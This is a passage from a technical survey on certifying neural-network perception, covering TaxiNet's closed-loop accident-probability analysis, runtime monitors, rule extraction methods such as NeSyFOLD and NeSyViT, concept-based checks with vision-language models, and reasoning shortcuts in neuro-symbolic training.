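Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, calculate the probability of an accident without looking inside the network. They proceed as follows:

1. Divide the taxiway into five positions, each 3.2 metres wide, and the headings into left, straight and right, with boundaries at about 12 degrees. This gives 15 possible states of the aircraft.
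2. Run the network on 11,108 images for which the true state is known, and count how often it gives each estimate in each true state.
3. Convert the counts into probabilities. The resulting table replaces both the camera and the network, so the network can be as large as its developers like.
4. Describe the controller and the aircraft's movement as simple rules over the same states.
5. Combine the table with these rules. The probability of moving from state s to state s′ in one step is

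   P(s → s′) = Σ α(y | s)

   where α(y | s) is the probability of estimate y in state s, and the sum runs over every estimate whose steering command takes the aircraft from s to s′.
6. Give the combined model to PRISM, a probabilistic model checker. PRISM takes account of every possible run and calculates the probability that the aircraft reaches an accident state within N steps.

The counts for heading show what the table contains.

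| True heading | Read as left | Read as straight | Read as right | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 2,010 | 91 | 0 | 95.7% |
| Straight | 2,139 | 4,748 | 148 | 67.5% |
| Right | 211 | 744 | 1,017 | 51.6% |

The network gets the heading right in 70% of the images, and most of its errors are in the same direction. When the aircraft is heading straight, the network reads it as turned left in 30% of images. If the aircraft is on the centre line, the controller responds by steering right, which turns the aircraft to the heading the network misreads most often. The researchers suspect that the camera's position causes this bias.

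To keep the model small, they treat position errors and heading errors as independent, though they note that a single table covering both would be more precise.

### A miniature with three positions

The following example, including its error rates, is invented and simple enough to work through by hand. Suppose the aircraft is always at the left edge, the centre or the right edge, and its heading doesn't matter. The controller moves the aircraft one position to the right if the estimate is "left edge", moves it one position to the left if the estimate is "right edge", and keeps it in place if the estimate is "centre".

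| True position | Read as left edge | Read as centre | Read as right edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left edge | 80% | 18% | 2% |
| Centre | 5% | 90% | 5% |
| Right edge | 2% | 18% | 80% |

An aircraft at the left edge has an 80% chance of returning to the centre and an 18% chance of staying at the edge. In the remaining 2% of cases, the network mistakes the left edge for the right, so the controller steers left and the aircraft leaves the taxiway. The right edge is the mirror image. An aircraft at the centre has a 10% chance of moving to one of the edges.

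| Step | At the centre | At an edge | Off the taxiway |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 90% | 10% | 0% |
| 2 | 89% | 10.8% | 0.2% |
| 3 | 88.74% | 10.84% | 0.42% |
| 4 | 88.54% | 10.83% | 0.63% |

At each step, the last column grows by 2% of the share that was at an edge one step earlier. It reaches about 19% after 100 steps, so an accident probability means little without the number of steps.

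The network in this example is right about 89% of the time, but that figure is a poor measure of safety. If the network mistook one edge for the other in 4% of cases instead of 2%, and an edge for the centre in 16% instead of 18%, its accuracy would be unchanged but the probability of an accident would roughly double. A developer who wants a safer aircraft should first work on reducing how often the network mistakes one edge for the other.

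### A monitor made of extracted rules

Păsăreanu and colleagues also measured how a rule-based monitor affects the safety of the whole system. They used Prophecy to extract rules that predict when TaxiNet's estimate is wrong by more than 1 metre or 5 degrees. One published rule has eight conditions, including "neuron 85 in the first dense layer is at most −0.998". If an image satisfies one of the rules, the monitor rejects it and the system takes another image. After a set number of rejections in a row, the system hands control to a fallback such as the pilot.

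The monitor accepted 9,125 of the 11,108 images, or 82.1%. The researchers built new error tables from the accepted images and ran PRISM again. The probabilities of leaving the taxiway and of turning too far both fell. They published these results only as curves, without the values. A hand calculation from their model code gives a probability of leaving the taxiway within four steps of about 0.9% without the monitor and 0.4% with it.

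So the monitor roughly halves the risk, even though nobody knows what neuron 85 responds to. Prophecy did much worse as a monitor for CIFAR-10 photographs, where, unlike with TaxiNet, the network made few errors for it to learn from.

A probability of 0.4% is still one in 250. The researchers consider a short horizon sufficient because the system only steers the aircraft from one waypoint to the next, and a separate planner sets the waypoints. But a taxi route has many waypoints. If the aircraft started each of 20 stretches centred and straight, a risk of 0.4% per stretch would add up to about 8%. Because the system was at an early stage, Boeing was more interested in the trends than in the exact values. It decided to retrain the network after seeing the error tables.

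The model probably underestimates how often the monitor hands over to the pilot. It gives each new image a 17.9% chance of rejection regardless of whether the previous one was rejected, so the chance of three rejections in a row is only 0.6%. But consecutive images are nearly identical, so if the monitor rejects one, it will probably reject the next.

### Deriving the requirement from the aircraft

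The closed-loop analysis starts with the network's errors and works out what happens to the aircraft. One can also work backwards from the aircraft's safety to find which errors are acceptable. In the miniature, only two mistakes can cause an accident, so the requirement is "never estimate *right edge* at the left edge, or *left edge* at the right edge". Mistaking an edge for the centre is allowed. This requirement accepts exactly those networks that keep the aircraft safe.

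Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, automate this reasoning. They describe the controller and the aircraft as a state machine and first check that the aircraft stays safe if every estimate is correct. Then they let the estimates take any value. An algorithm marks the accident states, works backwards to find every estimate that leads to one, and removes those estimates. The result is the weakest assumption, the least demanding condition on perception that guarantees safety. The researchers prove that the aircraft stays safe if and only if the camera and network together satisfy it.

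They applied this to a version of the taxiing system with three positions and three headings. One of the resulting conditions concerns an aircraft that is between 2.7 and 8 metres to the right of the centre line and is also turned to the right by more than about 12 degrees. The estimate then has to be one of the following:

- near the centre, heading right
- right of the centre, heading straight
- right of the centre, heading right

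All three make the controller steer left, which is what the aircraft needs. The condition tolerates estimates that are wrong but harmless.

This condition is much closer to a written requirement than a Prophecy rule. It refers to metres and degrees, a reviewer can see the reason for it, and it remains valid if engineers retrain the network, because it depends only on the controller and the aircraft. The researchers' industrial partner uses such conditions to help work out requirements for the network. Engineers can test the condition on any image with a known true state. TaxiNet does badly on it. Multiplying the published error rates for position and heading gives only a 74% probability that its estimate is one of the three allowed.

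The closed-loop result also depends heavily on how researchers divide the taxiway. With three positions instead of five, a centred aircraft that turns right once is already at the edge, and going straight on takes it off the taxiway. The published error rates give a 6% probability of leaving the taxiway in two steps with three positions, compared with about 0.9% in four steps with five. Both versions use the same network and the same 11,108 images. A certifier should ask for the calculation to be repeated with finer divisions until the answer stops changing.

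A proof that perception meets the assumption is still missing. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (Komendantskaya, 2025) splits a safety proof for a system that contains a neural network into three parts: the network has some mathematical property, this property implies that its answers about the real world are acceptable, and acceptable answers keep the whole system safe. Assumption generation supplies the third part. Păsăreanu and colleagues consider a formal proof of the first two infeasible for TaxiNet because it would require a mathematical model of the camera and everything it might see.

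### Monitoring the assumption

If nobody can prove the assumption in advance, a monitor can check it during operation. But the assumption refers to the aircraft's true position, which the system can only estimate from camera images. Păsăreanu and colleagues therefore derive a second assumption that refers only to the sequence of estimates.

In the miniature, this monitor only has to count the network's estimates. The aircraft starts at the centre. Each "left edge" estimate moves it one position to the right, and each "right edge" estimate moves it one position to the left. If the network outputs "left edge" twice in a row, the second command would take the aircraft off the right side, so the monitor stops the system without having to identify which estimate was wrong.

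The monitor for the real case study is also small. With three positions, it has 7 states, while the model of the controller and aircraft has 99. With 101 positions, the monitor has 301 states and the model has 92,709. A laptop generated the larger monitor in 82 seconds. The 7 states match the seven safe combinations of position and heading that the aircraft can reach in the model. In effect, the monitor uses dead reckoning: it calculates where the aircraft must be, given its starting point and the commands since then. PRISM confirmed that the modelled aircraft never has an accident with this monitor in place.

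The guarantee therefore depends on how accurately the model describes the aircraft's movement. In the model, a command always has the same effect, but on a wet taxiway in a crosswind the effect might differ, and the monitor's estimate of the aircraft's position would gradually drift from the true one. The researchers mention that other sensors could sometimes supply the true position, which would make the monitor more reliable and less restrictive.

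A monitor that keeps stopping the aircraft is also of little use. The researchers calculated the probability that each of two versions of TaxiNet violates the assumption at some point. Both probabilities approached 100% as the number of steps grew, though much more slowly for the more accurate version. This is expected, because the monitor stops the modelled aircraft exactly when the aircraft would otherwise have had an accident, so the frequency of stops still depends on how good the network is.

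### Rules for features of the scene

The rules in the TaxiNet monitor predict errors but don't identify what in the scene causes them. Feature-guided analysis, a variant of Prophecy, is meant to make the rules easier to understand. People label the images with features such as "shadow: present" or "centre line: absent". As Gopinath and colleagues explain, Prophecy then looks for patterns of neurons that predict a feature instead of the network's output. For example, a rule might be that the centre line is absent if certain neurons exceed certain thresholds.

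Such a rule gives reviewers the name they need for a pattern of neurons. It could also help monitor the operational design domain. If the system is meant to operate only where the centre line is visible, a rule that detects when the line is missing could trigger a handover to the pilot.

*Feature-Guided Analysis of Neural Networks* (2025), a replication study, measured the rules' precision and recall and found that both varied widely. On TaxiNet test images, the three rules for an absent centre line, a shadow, and an aircraft on the left had 100% precision, while the rule for absent skid marks had 0%. On the training images, recall ranged from 97.8% for light skid marks to 40% for an absent centre line.

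The rule for an absent centre line was correct for every test image it applied to, but it missed 60% of the training images without a centre line. A missing centre line is presumably among the most dangerous conditions for a network meant to locate it, so a certifier could not rely on this rule alone as an alarm.

The replication study also applied the method to YOLOv4, an object-detection network. The rule for the presence of a vehicle had a precision of 91%, and the rule for its absence had a precision of 69%. The rule for absence matters more for a driving system, because wrongly concluding that the road is clear is the more dangerous mistake.

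Low recall may be fixable by combining several rules for the same feature, so that one rule can catch images that another misses. *Ensembles-based Feature Guided Analysis* (Formica, 2026) tested this on two image datasets, one of them MNIST's handwritten digits. Recall on test images rose by 26% and 31%, while precision fell by less than 1%. The experiments did not include TaxiNet. Combining rules also makes the result longer and therefore harder to read.

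### When the light changes

Every accident probability so far depends on error rates measured on one set of 11,108 images. *Closed-loop Analysis* states that these images must be independent samples of what the camera will see in operation, and that conditions must not change over time. The error rates may be very different at another airport or in fog.

One reply is to calculate confidence intervals. Păsăreanu and colleagues did this with a tool that uses the number of images behind each error rate to calculate a range for the accident probability. For four steps, the ranges lie below 4% for leaving the taxiway and below 6% for turning too far. The tool could not analyze more than four steps within two hours.

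The intervals also leave out any mistake that never occurred in the data. TaxiNet never mistook a left heading for a right heading in the 2,101 images with a left heading, so the calculation treats this mistake as impossible. By the 3/n estimate, the true rate could be as high as one in 700. More importantly, a confidence interval only covers the uncertainty from having a limited number of images. If all the images come from sunny days, collecting more of them narrows the interval but doesn't show how TaxiNet performs in fog.

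*Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (Watson, Alur and colleagues) divides the TaxiNet images into bright and dark ones. The network estimated the heading correctly in 91.25% of the bright images and 53.87% of the dark ones. When the aircraft was on the centre line and heading straight, the network gave the correct estimate 499 times in dark images but wrongly reported a left heading 621 times. In bright images, the counts were 964 and 44. Much of the leftward bias in the original error table evidently comes from poor light.

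They then built a separate error table for each kind of light and calculated the probability of an accident over two 20-step periods. They assumed that the aircraft starts centred and straight with a probability of at least 90%, and that it has the worst possible start in the remaining cases.

| Light in the two periods | Probability of an accident |
|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 3.0% |
| Bright, then dark | 32.3% |
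| Dark, then bright | 36.8% |
| Dark, then dark | 55.1% |
| Single table for all images | 30.7% |

The single table overstates the risk in bright light by a factor of ten and understates it in the dark by nearly half. An operator who saw only the 30.7% figure would probably abandon the system, but one who saw the separate figures would have reason to restrict it to bright light and improve the network for the dark.

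Separate tables also partly correct a subtler error. A single table treats the light as if it were drawn afresh for every image, so a bad image is usually followed by a better one. Real darkness lasts, and so do other causes of mistakes, such as a shadow across the taxiway. In the miniature, suppose a shadow makes the network report "left edge" when the aircraft is at the centre. If errors are independent, the probability that the network makes this mistake and then reports "left edge" again at the right edge is 5% × 2%, or one in 1,000. If the shadow always affects two images in a row, the probability is 5%, fifty times higher. Dividing the images by light does not correct for causes that persist within a period.

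Nobody knows in advance when clouds will arrive, so Watson and colleagues also derive a bound for any order of bright and dark periods. If the accident probability in one period is at most ε whatever the light, and an aircraft that survives the period is still well enough placed for the same limit to hold again, then the probability over k periods is at most

1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ

For TaxiNet in mixed light, they could show this with ε = 0.306. After five periods the bound is 84%, which is valid but of little use. For bright light alone, they could use ε = 0.01, which gives a bound of about 10% after ten periods, or 200 steps. Both bounds hold only from a suitable starting position. Watson and colleagues warn that the probabilities "should be taken with a grain of salt" because the models are highly simplified.

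The method requires someone to list the relevant conditions and collect labelled images for each one. It can cover rain if engineers have photographed the taxiway in rain at every combination of position and heading, but it gives no figure for a condition missing from the list. The assumption derived from the controller and the aircraft avoids this problem because it contains no error rates and is the same in any weather. In unfamiliar conditions, a monitor based on this assumption would stop the aircraft more often but would still keep it on the taxiway, as long as the model of the aircraft's movement is accurate.

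## NeSyFOLD: turning an image classifier into a logic program

NeSyFOLD replaces the last layers of an image classifier with a list of rules about named things in the image, such as "if there is a bed, the room is a bedroom". It first finds the parts of the network that best separate the classes and then looks for names that fit them, whereas in the feature-guided analysis of TaxiNet, people first chose the features and then looked for neurons that matched them.

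The method is for convolutional networks, which consist largely of layers of filters. Each filter detects one small pattern anywhere in the image and produces a feature map, a grid of numbers recording how strongly each place matches. Filters in the last convolutional layer often respond to objects or parts of objects. For this reason, the review *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes convolutional networks as well suited to rule extraction.

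### From filter responses to rules

Padalkar, Wang and Gupta (2024), in *NeSyFOLD*, start with a trained network and proceed as follows:

1. Run the network on every training image and record the feature maps of the last convolutional layer.
2. Reduce each map to one number by squaring its values, adding them up and taking the square root. A map with the values 0, 3, 4 and 0 gives 5.
3. Set a threshold for each filter, equal to 0.6 times the mean of its numbers over all training images plus 0.7 times their standard deviation. If the mean is 10 and the standard deviation is 4, the threshold is 8.8.
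4. Write 1 if the filter's number exceeds the threshold ("on") and 0 otherwise ("off"), so that each image becomes a row of ones and zeros.
5. Give these rows and the class of each image to FOLD-SE-M, a program that learns rules with exceptions.
6. Name every filter that appears in the rules.

FOLD-SE-M learns rules with exceptions, such as "it flies if it is a bird, unless it is a penguin". To learn a rule for bedrooms, it adds conditions that keep the bedrooms and exclude other rooms. If some other rooms still satisfy the rule, it swaps the two groups and learns what those rooms have in common, which becomes the exception. Exceptions can have their own exceptions. The finished rules form an ordered list, and the first one that applies determines the class.

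To name the filters, the researchers use a collection of pictures in which people have marked the object each pixel belongs to. For each filter, a program picks the ten pictures the filter responds to most strongly and scores the objects that fill the regions where it responds. If the scores are 0.5 for cabinets, 0.4 for doors and 0.1 for drawers, the filter's name is "cabinets", or "cabinets, door" if the engineer allows a margin of 0.1.

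The convolutional layers still run in operation, so NeSyFOLD replaces only part of the network. A certifier can read the rules but has to trust the filters they depend on.

### Eight rules for three kinds of road

The workshop version of *NeSyFOLD* (2023) includes a complete program that sorts photographs into desert roads, driveways and forest roads. In the program below, the numbers distinguish filters with the same name.

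| Rule | Result | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | forest road | trees2 on, house4 off, exception A does not apply |
| 2 | driveway | house5/building2 on |
| 3 | desert road | trees1 off, exception B does not apply |
| 4 | forest road | house2 off, trees2 off, trees3 on |
| 5 | driveway | house5/building2 off, road2 off |
| 6 | forest road | road2 off |
| A | exception to 1 | trees3 off, house3/building1 on |
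| B | exception to 3 | ground1/road1 off, house1 on |

One of the photographs switches on trees2 and trees3 but not house4. Exception A requires trees3 to be off, so it does not apply. Rule 1 therefore classifies the photograph as a forest road, and the program never reaches the other rules. A logic interpreter called s(CASP) can print such a chain of reasons for any image.

The program classifies 83% of test images correctly. Padalkar and colleagues paraphrase rule 1 as "trees and no houses or buildings", but the exception cannot apply when trees3 is on, so the image then counts as a forest road even if house3/building1 is on.

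The rules use ten filters, which can be on or off in only 1,024 combinations, so an engineer can check them all. This reveals some ordinary software faults. Rule 6 can never apply because it needs road2 to be off, but the program reaches it only if house5/building2 is off (otherwise rule 2 would have applied) and road2 is on (otherwise rule 5 would have applied). No rule covers 110 of the combinations, so images that produce them get no class. An image that turns all ten filters off is classified as "desert road", which could easily happen with a photograph of the open sea.

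Nobody could find such faults by reading the layers that the rules replaced. The structural coverage that DO-178C requires would also expose rule 6, because no test could make it run.

### Accuracy, fidelity and size

The next table compares the program with the original network, a standard design called VGG16. Size is the total number of conditions in all the rules. The last two columns are for ERIC, an earlier method that Townsend, Kasioumis and Inakoshi published in 2021.

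| Images | Network accuracy | Program accuracy | Fidelity | Size | ERIC fidelity | ERIC size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 kinds of room | 97% | 92% | 93% | 28 | 89% | 52 |
| 3 kinds of room | 94% | 84% | 85% | 49 | 82% | 118 |
| 5 kinds of room | 85% | 64% | 67% | 131 | 65% | 171 |
| 10 kinds of room | 70% | 42% | 46% | 131 | 39% | 208 |
| 43 traffic signs | 98% | 75% | 75% | 418 | 73% | 626 |

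Fidelity falls steeply as the number of room types grows. Padalkar and colleagues attribute this to needing more filters for more classes, since applying a threshold to each filter loses information. The number of classes can't be the only cause, because fidelity is much higher for 43 traffic signs than for 10 kinds of room. Signs have crisp shapes, whereas an office and a home office contain much the same furniture.

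The figure for ten rooms also depends on the researchers' choice to build those rules only from the 10% of images in each class on which the network was most confident. The workshop paper, which does not mention this selection, reports a fidelity of 23%, with a standard deviation of 19 points between runs.

ERIC also applies thresholds to filters, but it learns its rules with a method similar to a decision tree and leaves people to name the filters. NeSyFOLD's rules are much shorter, but its fidelity is only slightly higher. The published fidelity averages are 78% for NeSyFOLD and 70% for ERIC, but ERIC's average covers only five of the seven image sets, and NeSyFOLD averages 73% on those five. ERIC's code is proprietary, so Padalkar and colleagues took its results from its developers' papers instead of running it.

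As with decision trees, a fidelity of 85% is too low for the program to serve as safety evidence about the network.

### Information lost at the threshold

With the example's threshold of 8.8, responses of 8.7 and 8.9 get opposite values, while 8.9 and 30 get the same value. The original network's last layers could use a response's strength and its position in the image. The method discards the position when it reduces the feature map to one number.

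Some properties do not divide naturally into on and off. Goodfire's *The World Inside Neural Networks* reports that image models represent colours on smooth surfaces arranged by hue, saturation and lightness. A rule that distinguishes amber from red would have to set a boundary somewhere on such a surface.

One remedy is to account for the thresholds when training the network. Padalkar and colleagues first tried an existing method, Elite BackProp, which makes each class depend on a few filters that respond strongly. It reduced the average program from 120 conditions to 36 and raised average fidelity from 78% to 80%.

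In *Improving Interpretability and Accuracy in Neuro-Symbolic Rule Extraction Using Class-Specific Sparse Filters*, Padalkar, Lee and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned a few filters to each class, 5 or 20 depending on the task. During training, they penalised the network unless the assigned filters gave values near 1 for images of that class and all other filters gave values near 0. Rounding the values to 0 or 1 then loses little information. The average gap in accuracy between network and program shrank from 12 percentage points with Elite BackProp to 3, and average fidelity rose to 87%. However, fidelity was still only 63% for images of ten kinds of room.

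The researchers conclude that applying thresholds after training was the root cause of the lost accuracy, but one of their own variants casts some doubt on this. They trained a network normally for 50 rounds, chose the filters that responded most strongly to each class, and applied the same penalty for another 50 rounds. The gap stayed at 13 points. Evidently it also matters which filters are assigned to each class and how soon training begins to shape them.

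Another variant shows how little fidelity means when the rules replace the network. The researchers trained the filters with the penalty alone and never trained the network to classify, so its predictions were no better than guessing, at 50% accuracy for two classes and 33% for three. The rules matched these predictions only 24% of the time on average, yet they classified 79% of images correctly, slightly more than the program made with Elite BackProp. FOLD-SE-M must have learned from the true classes, since the network's predictions contained almost no information about them. TREPAN, by contrast, trains its tree on the network's outputs. NeSyFOLD's fidelity is therefore a by-product of accuracy, because the rules match the network mostly where both are right.

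### Filters that respond to several things

A filter can respond to more than one kind of object, and NeSyFOLD names it accordingly. A program for bathrooms, bedrooms and kitchens contains a filter named "countertop, toilet, sink". If a rule requires this filter to be on, the reader cannot tell whether a toilet or a kitchen counter activated it. Several filters can also share a name. The road program has three filters named "trees", and rule 4 classifies an image as a forest road if one of them is off and another is on. Read by the filters' names, the rule requires trees to be both absent and present.

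Padalkar and colleagues tested the names by eye. They took test images that the program had classified correctly, looked at the filters that the deciding rule required to be on, and counted a name as fitting if at least one of its objects was visible in the region where the filter responded. Names fitted more often when the researchers allowed longer ones, as one would expect, since a name with four objects has four chances to match.

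This test leaves out the cases a certifier would worry about most. It excludes images that the program got wrong, where a misleading name may be the reason. It also covers only filters that are on, though many conditions require a filter to be off. "House4 off" means "no house" only if the filter responds to every house, and neither the ten pictures used to name the filter nor the check by eye provides evidence that it does.

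An experiment with beaches gives some idea of how often filters miss things. The researchers trained a network on deserts, highways and lakes, then wrote a rule by hand that labels an image a beach if the filters for sand and water are both on. The network had never been trained on beaches, yet the rule recognised 690 of 1,000 beach photographs. In the other 31%, at least one of the two filters was off. The researchers tried the rule only on beaches, so the result does not show how many lakes with sandy shores it would misclassify as beaches.

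Work from autumn 2026 gives a more encouraging picture of single neurons. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, from October, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire estimates that roughly 90% of neurons in one open language model have one main function, if positive and negative activations count separately. Anthropic's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, from November, found that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once.

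These results weaken the assumption that naming single neurons is hopeless, but they don't show that the names given to an image classifier's filters are correct. Cammarata's estimate is for a language model, and a filter that slides across an image is a different kind of unit. Under Anthropic's finding, a neuron could still contribute one concept on one input and another on the next, but a name in a rule has to fit every image. Even if 90% of filters had one main function, a program with ten filters would on average include one that didn't, and the other filters could still respond to something else on some images.

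### The version for vision transformers

Many newer image models are vision transformers, which have no convolutional filters in their main layers. They cut the image into patches, exchange information between all the patches, and collect the result in one summary vector. Their neurons tend to mix concepts more than the filters of convolutional networks do.

Padalkar and Gupta (2025), in *Symbolic Rule Extraction From Attention-Guided Sparse Representations in Vision Transformers*, therefore add a layer designed for rules. Their method, NeSyViT, replaces the transformer's classification layer with 128 neurons whose outputs lie between 0 and 1. Training rewards three properties: images of the same class should produce similar outputs, most outputs should be near 0, and every output should be close to either 0 or 1. For the last of these, the researchers minimise the entropy of each output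 z:

−z·ln(z) − (1 − z)·ln(1 − z)

This is 0.69 at z = 0.5 and 0.06 at z = 0.99, so neurons with outputs near 0.5 add more to the loss. FOLD-SE-M then learns rules from the rounded outputs as before.

The next table compares the accuracy of the programs, with their sizes in brackets.

| Images | NeSyFOLD | With Elite BackProp | With class-specific filters | NeSyViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 kinds of room | 92% (28) | 92% (12) | 98% (5) | 100% (2) |
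| 3 kinds of room | 84% (49) | 86% (16) | 95% (7) | 99% (3) |
| 5 kinds of room | 64% (131) | 67% (30) | 75% (8) | 98% (5) |
| 10 kinds of room | 42% (131) | 44% (65) | 61% (29) | 94% (14) |
| 43 traffic signs | 75% (418) | 85% (99) | 95% (43) | 98% (51) |

NeSyViT's programs were also more accurate than an ordinary vision transformer, by 5 points on average and by 18 points when classifying ten kinds of room. This gain may not come from the rules, because the two transformers had different training objectives and the comparison cannot separate the effect of the rules from that of the training. Padalkar and Gupta do not report fidelity, which has no obvious definition here because the modified transformer has no classification layer of its own to compare the rules with.

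The small programs are less of an achievement than they seem. For 43 traffic signs, NeSyViT needs 43 rules with 44 different neurons, or about one neuron per sign. Its training encourages this by teaching each neuron to be on mainly for one class. The class-specific filters have the same objective, and their program for the signs has 43 conditions. A rule such as "if neuron 17 is on, the sign is a stop sign" only repeats the network's decision. Prophecy's rule for the digit 5 had the same weakness. Researchers in this field use the size of a rule set to measure how easy it is to understand, and by that measure the best explanation would be one that only restates the network's output.

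The program for three kinds of room has only three rules:

1. If the "bed" neuron is on, the room is a bedroom.
2. Otherwise, if the "water cooler, tray, refrigerator, range" neuron is off, it is a bathroom.
3. Otherwise, if a second "refrigerator" neuron is on, it is a kitchen.

It classifies 99% of test images correctly but defines a bathroom only by what is absent, so a garage with no bed and no kitchen equipment would count as one. The neurons' names are also doubtful. Padalkar and Gupta looked at the images that activated each neuron most strongly and found that only the "bed" neuron clearly responded to one concept. They acknowledge that the naming method, which they took from NeSyFOLD, can mislead when applied to transformers. They also mention a related method, VisionLogic, that uses causal tests to check the link between neurons and concepts. If removing the bed from an image does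 not switch the "bed" neuron off, for example, the name is wrong. Such a test is stronger evidence for a name than overlap in ten pictures.

### Asking a vision-language model

Another approach takes concepts from a vision-language model, which learns from images together with text, instead of naming neurons. Two methods use such models to build programs. In Wüst, Stammer and colleagues' *Synthesizing Visual Concepts as Vision-Language Programs* (2026), the model describes each image in a structured form and an explicit program does the reasoning, because vision-language models often fail at systematic visual reasoning. In *Concept-RuleNet* (2026), a language model composes rules from concepts found in the training images, and a second model estimates how strongly each concept is present in a new image. This method reduced the share of invented concepts in the rules by up to half compared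 with earlier systems.

These programs explain their own answers, but a certifier may need evidence about an existing network. Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues (2024) address this need in *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models*. An engineer first writes a requirement in named concepts, such as "if the classifier outputs *truck*, the image fits *wheels* better than *ears*". The vision-language model CLIP is used to define these concepts by turning images and captions into vectors. A caption fits an image better when their vectors point more closely in the same direction.

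The classifier has its own internal vector z for each image. Mangal and colleagues fit a linear map that converts z into an approximation of CLIP's vector for the same image, Mz + b. If t₁ and t₂ are CLIP's vectors for *wheels* and *ears*, both scaled to length 1, the requirement demands that

(Mz + b)·t₁ > (Mz + b)·t₂

whenever *truck* has the highest score. The length of the image vector would appear on both sides, so it cancels. What remains is linear in z, and if the classifier computes its scores from z by weighted sums, those are linear too. A solver can then search a whole region of possible vectors for a violation without splitting cases on neurons or touching a pixel.

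Like the assumption derived for TaxiNet, this is close to a conventional requirement and still applies after the network is retrained, although the engineer has to fit the map again. Engineers can also connect a network to named concepts by training it on them from the start.

But the proof covers only the network's vector and the map. It does not show that the map reproduces CLIP's judgement on a new image, or that this judgement is right. CLIP misclassified nearly 2% of the cars and trucks in the Prophecy experiment, and wheels half hidden by snow are presumably harder to recognise.

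Suppose engineers use a vision-language model to check a network's behavior on 10,000 images. The network violates a requirement on 100 of them, and the checker misjudges the concepts on 2% of images, independently of the network's errors. The checker finds 98 of the violations and raises 198 false alarms, so about two-thirds of its alarms are false. Reviewing all 296 flagged images would be tedious but manageable. If the errors are not independent, the checker's 200 mistakes could include all 100 violations, and the test would find none of them. This could happen if both models learned mostly from photographs taken in good weather and both fail in fog.

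The checker therefore needs its own evidence. Under DO-178C, engineers who rely on a tool instead of checking something themselves may have to qualify the tool, which means showing that it works for that purpose. Qualifying a vision-language model would require images from the operational design domain in which people have labelled every concept in the requirements, such as wheels and ears, with separate error rates for fog, snow and darkness. The labelled images would have to include those on which the network fails, because an average over easy images would hide the errors the checker shares with the network.

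## Driving and knee X-ray models that reason over named concepts

Some systems need no rule extraction because people write the rules before training starts. A neural network recognises named concepts in an image, such as "red light", and the rules turn these concepts into a decision. Ciatto and colleagues describe making a network follow human knowledge as the inverse of extracting knowledge from it. These systems start with the names and train the network to match them, whereas NeSyFOLD matches names to the filters of a trained network. A certifier can read the rules from the start but still has to check whether the network reports "red light" when the image shows one.

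### Training a network through a rule

Suppose a car must stop if there is a red light or a pedestrian, and may go otherwise. A network looks at an image from the dashboard camera and estimates a probability for each concept. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, give an example in which the estimates are 0.9 for a red light and 0.2 for a pedestrian. Three combinations require the car to stop:

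- red light, no pedestrian: 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72
- pedestrian, no red light: 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02
- both: 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18

The probability that the car must stop is their sum, 0.92. In general, if pᵢ is the estimated probability of concept i, and the estimates are independent of each other, the probability that a rule holds is

P(rule holds) = Σ Π pᵢ^cᵢ · (1 − pᵢ)^(1 − cᵢ)

The product runs over the concepts, and the sum runs over every combination of true (cᵢ = 1) and false (cᵢ = 0) values that satisfies the rule.

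DeepProbLog, a programming language that combines neural networks with probabilistic logic, uses this probability as its prediction. Each training image needs a label only for the correct decision, which avoids the expense of having people label every concept. Training adjusts the network's weights to make that decision more probable, and the correction passes back through the rule to the concepts.

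Semantic loss uses the same sum as a penalty during training. The penalty is −ln P, so it is 0.08 if the right decision for this image is to stop and 2.5 if the right decision is to go. A network trained this way can output the decision directly, and engineers can drop the rule after training, but the network may then break the rule on new images. DeepProbLog keeps the rule in the running software and assigns zero probability to any decision that contradicts the concepts, so a certifier can check much more.

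The sum can have 2ᵏ terms for k concepts, or about two million for 21 concepts. DeepProbLog compiles the rule into a circuit that does repeated parts of the calculation only once. This is often fast enough, but no known method is fast for every rule.

### Twenty-seven ways to make the right decision

A network trained this way can make every decision correctly while using the wrong concepts. *Neuro-Symbolic Continual Learning* (2023) called this problem a reasoning shortcut. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) showed how to count the shortcuts a rule allows.

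In the driving example, an image can show a red light, a pedestrian, both or neither. If the network always perceives a given situation in the same way, correctly or not, there are 4⁴ = 256 possible mappings from the four true situations to the four perceived ones. To get every decision right, the network has to perceive "neither" as "neither", since that is the only situation in which the car may go. It can perceive each of the other three as any of those three, because they all mean stop. This leaves 1 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 mappings, only one of which perceives every situation correctly. Another swaps red lights and pedestrians, and yet another reports only a red light whenever the car has to stop.

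Training can even reinforce a wrong mapping. If r is the estimate for a red light and q the estimate for a pedestrian, then

P(stop) = 1 − (1 − r)(1 − q)

Suppose the image with r = 0.9 and q = 0.2 actually shows a pedestrian and no red light. A small increase in r raises P(stop) by 0.8 times that increase, while an equal increase in q raises it by only 0.1 times that increase. Training therefore mostly raises r, even though there is no red light.

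Collecting more images doesn't help, because all 27 mappings give the right decision in all four situations. If no training image shows a red light and a pedestrian together, the network can map that situation to any of the four, and the number of mappings that fit the data rises to 36. Adding concepts also increases the number. If the car may go only when there is a green light, no red light and no pedestrian, seven of the eight possible situations require stopping, and there are 7⁷, or 823,543, mappings.

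Marconato and colleagues tested whether networks that add two handwritten digits learn shortcuts even when the training data contains every pair of digits. For each of three methods, they trained 30 networks that fitted the data almost perfectly. Shortcuts affected 97% of the networks trained with DeepProbLog, 83% of those trained with semantic loss, and all of those trained with Logic Tensor Networks, a method that works with degrees of truth. When the researchers made the networks process each digit separately, none learned a shortcut.

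Separate processing would also work for the stop rule. If the "red light" estimate could depend only on the traffic lights, and the "pedestrian" estimate only on the people, only the correct one of the 27 mappings would remain. But other software would first have to find the lights and the people in the image, which is a large part of the perception problem.

### The same network in an ambulance

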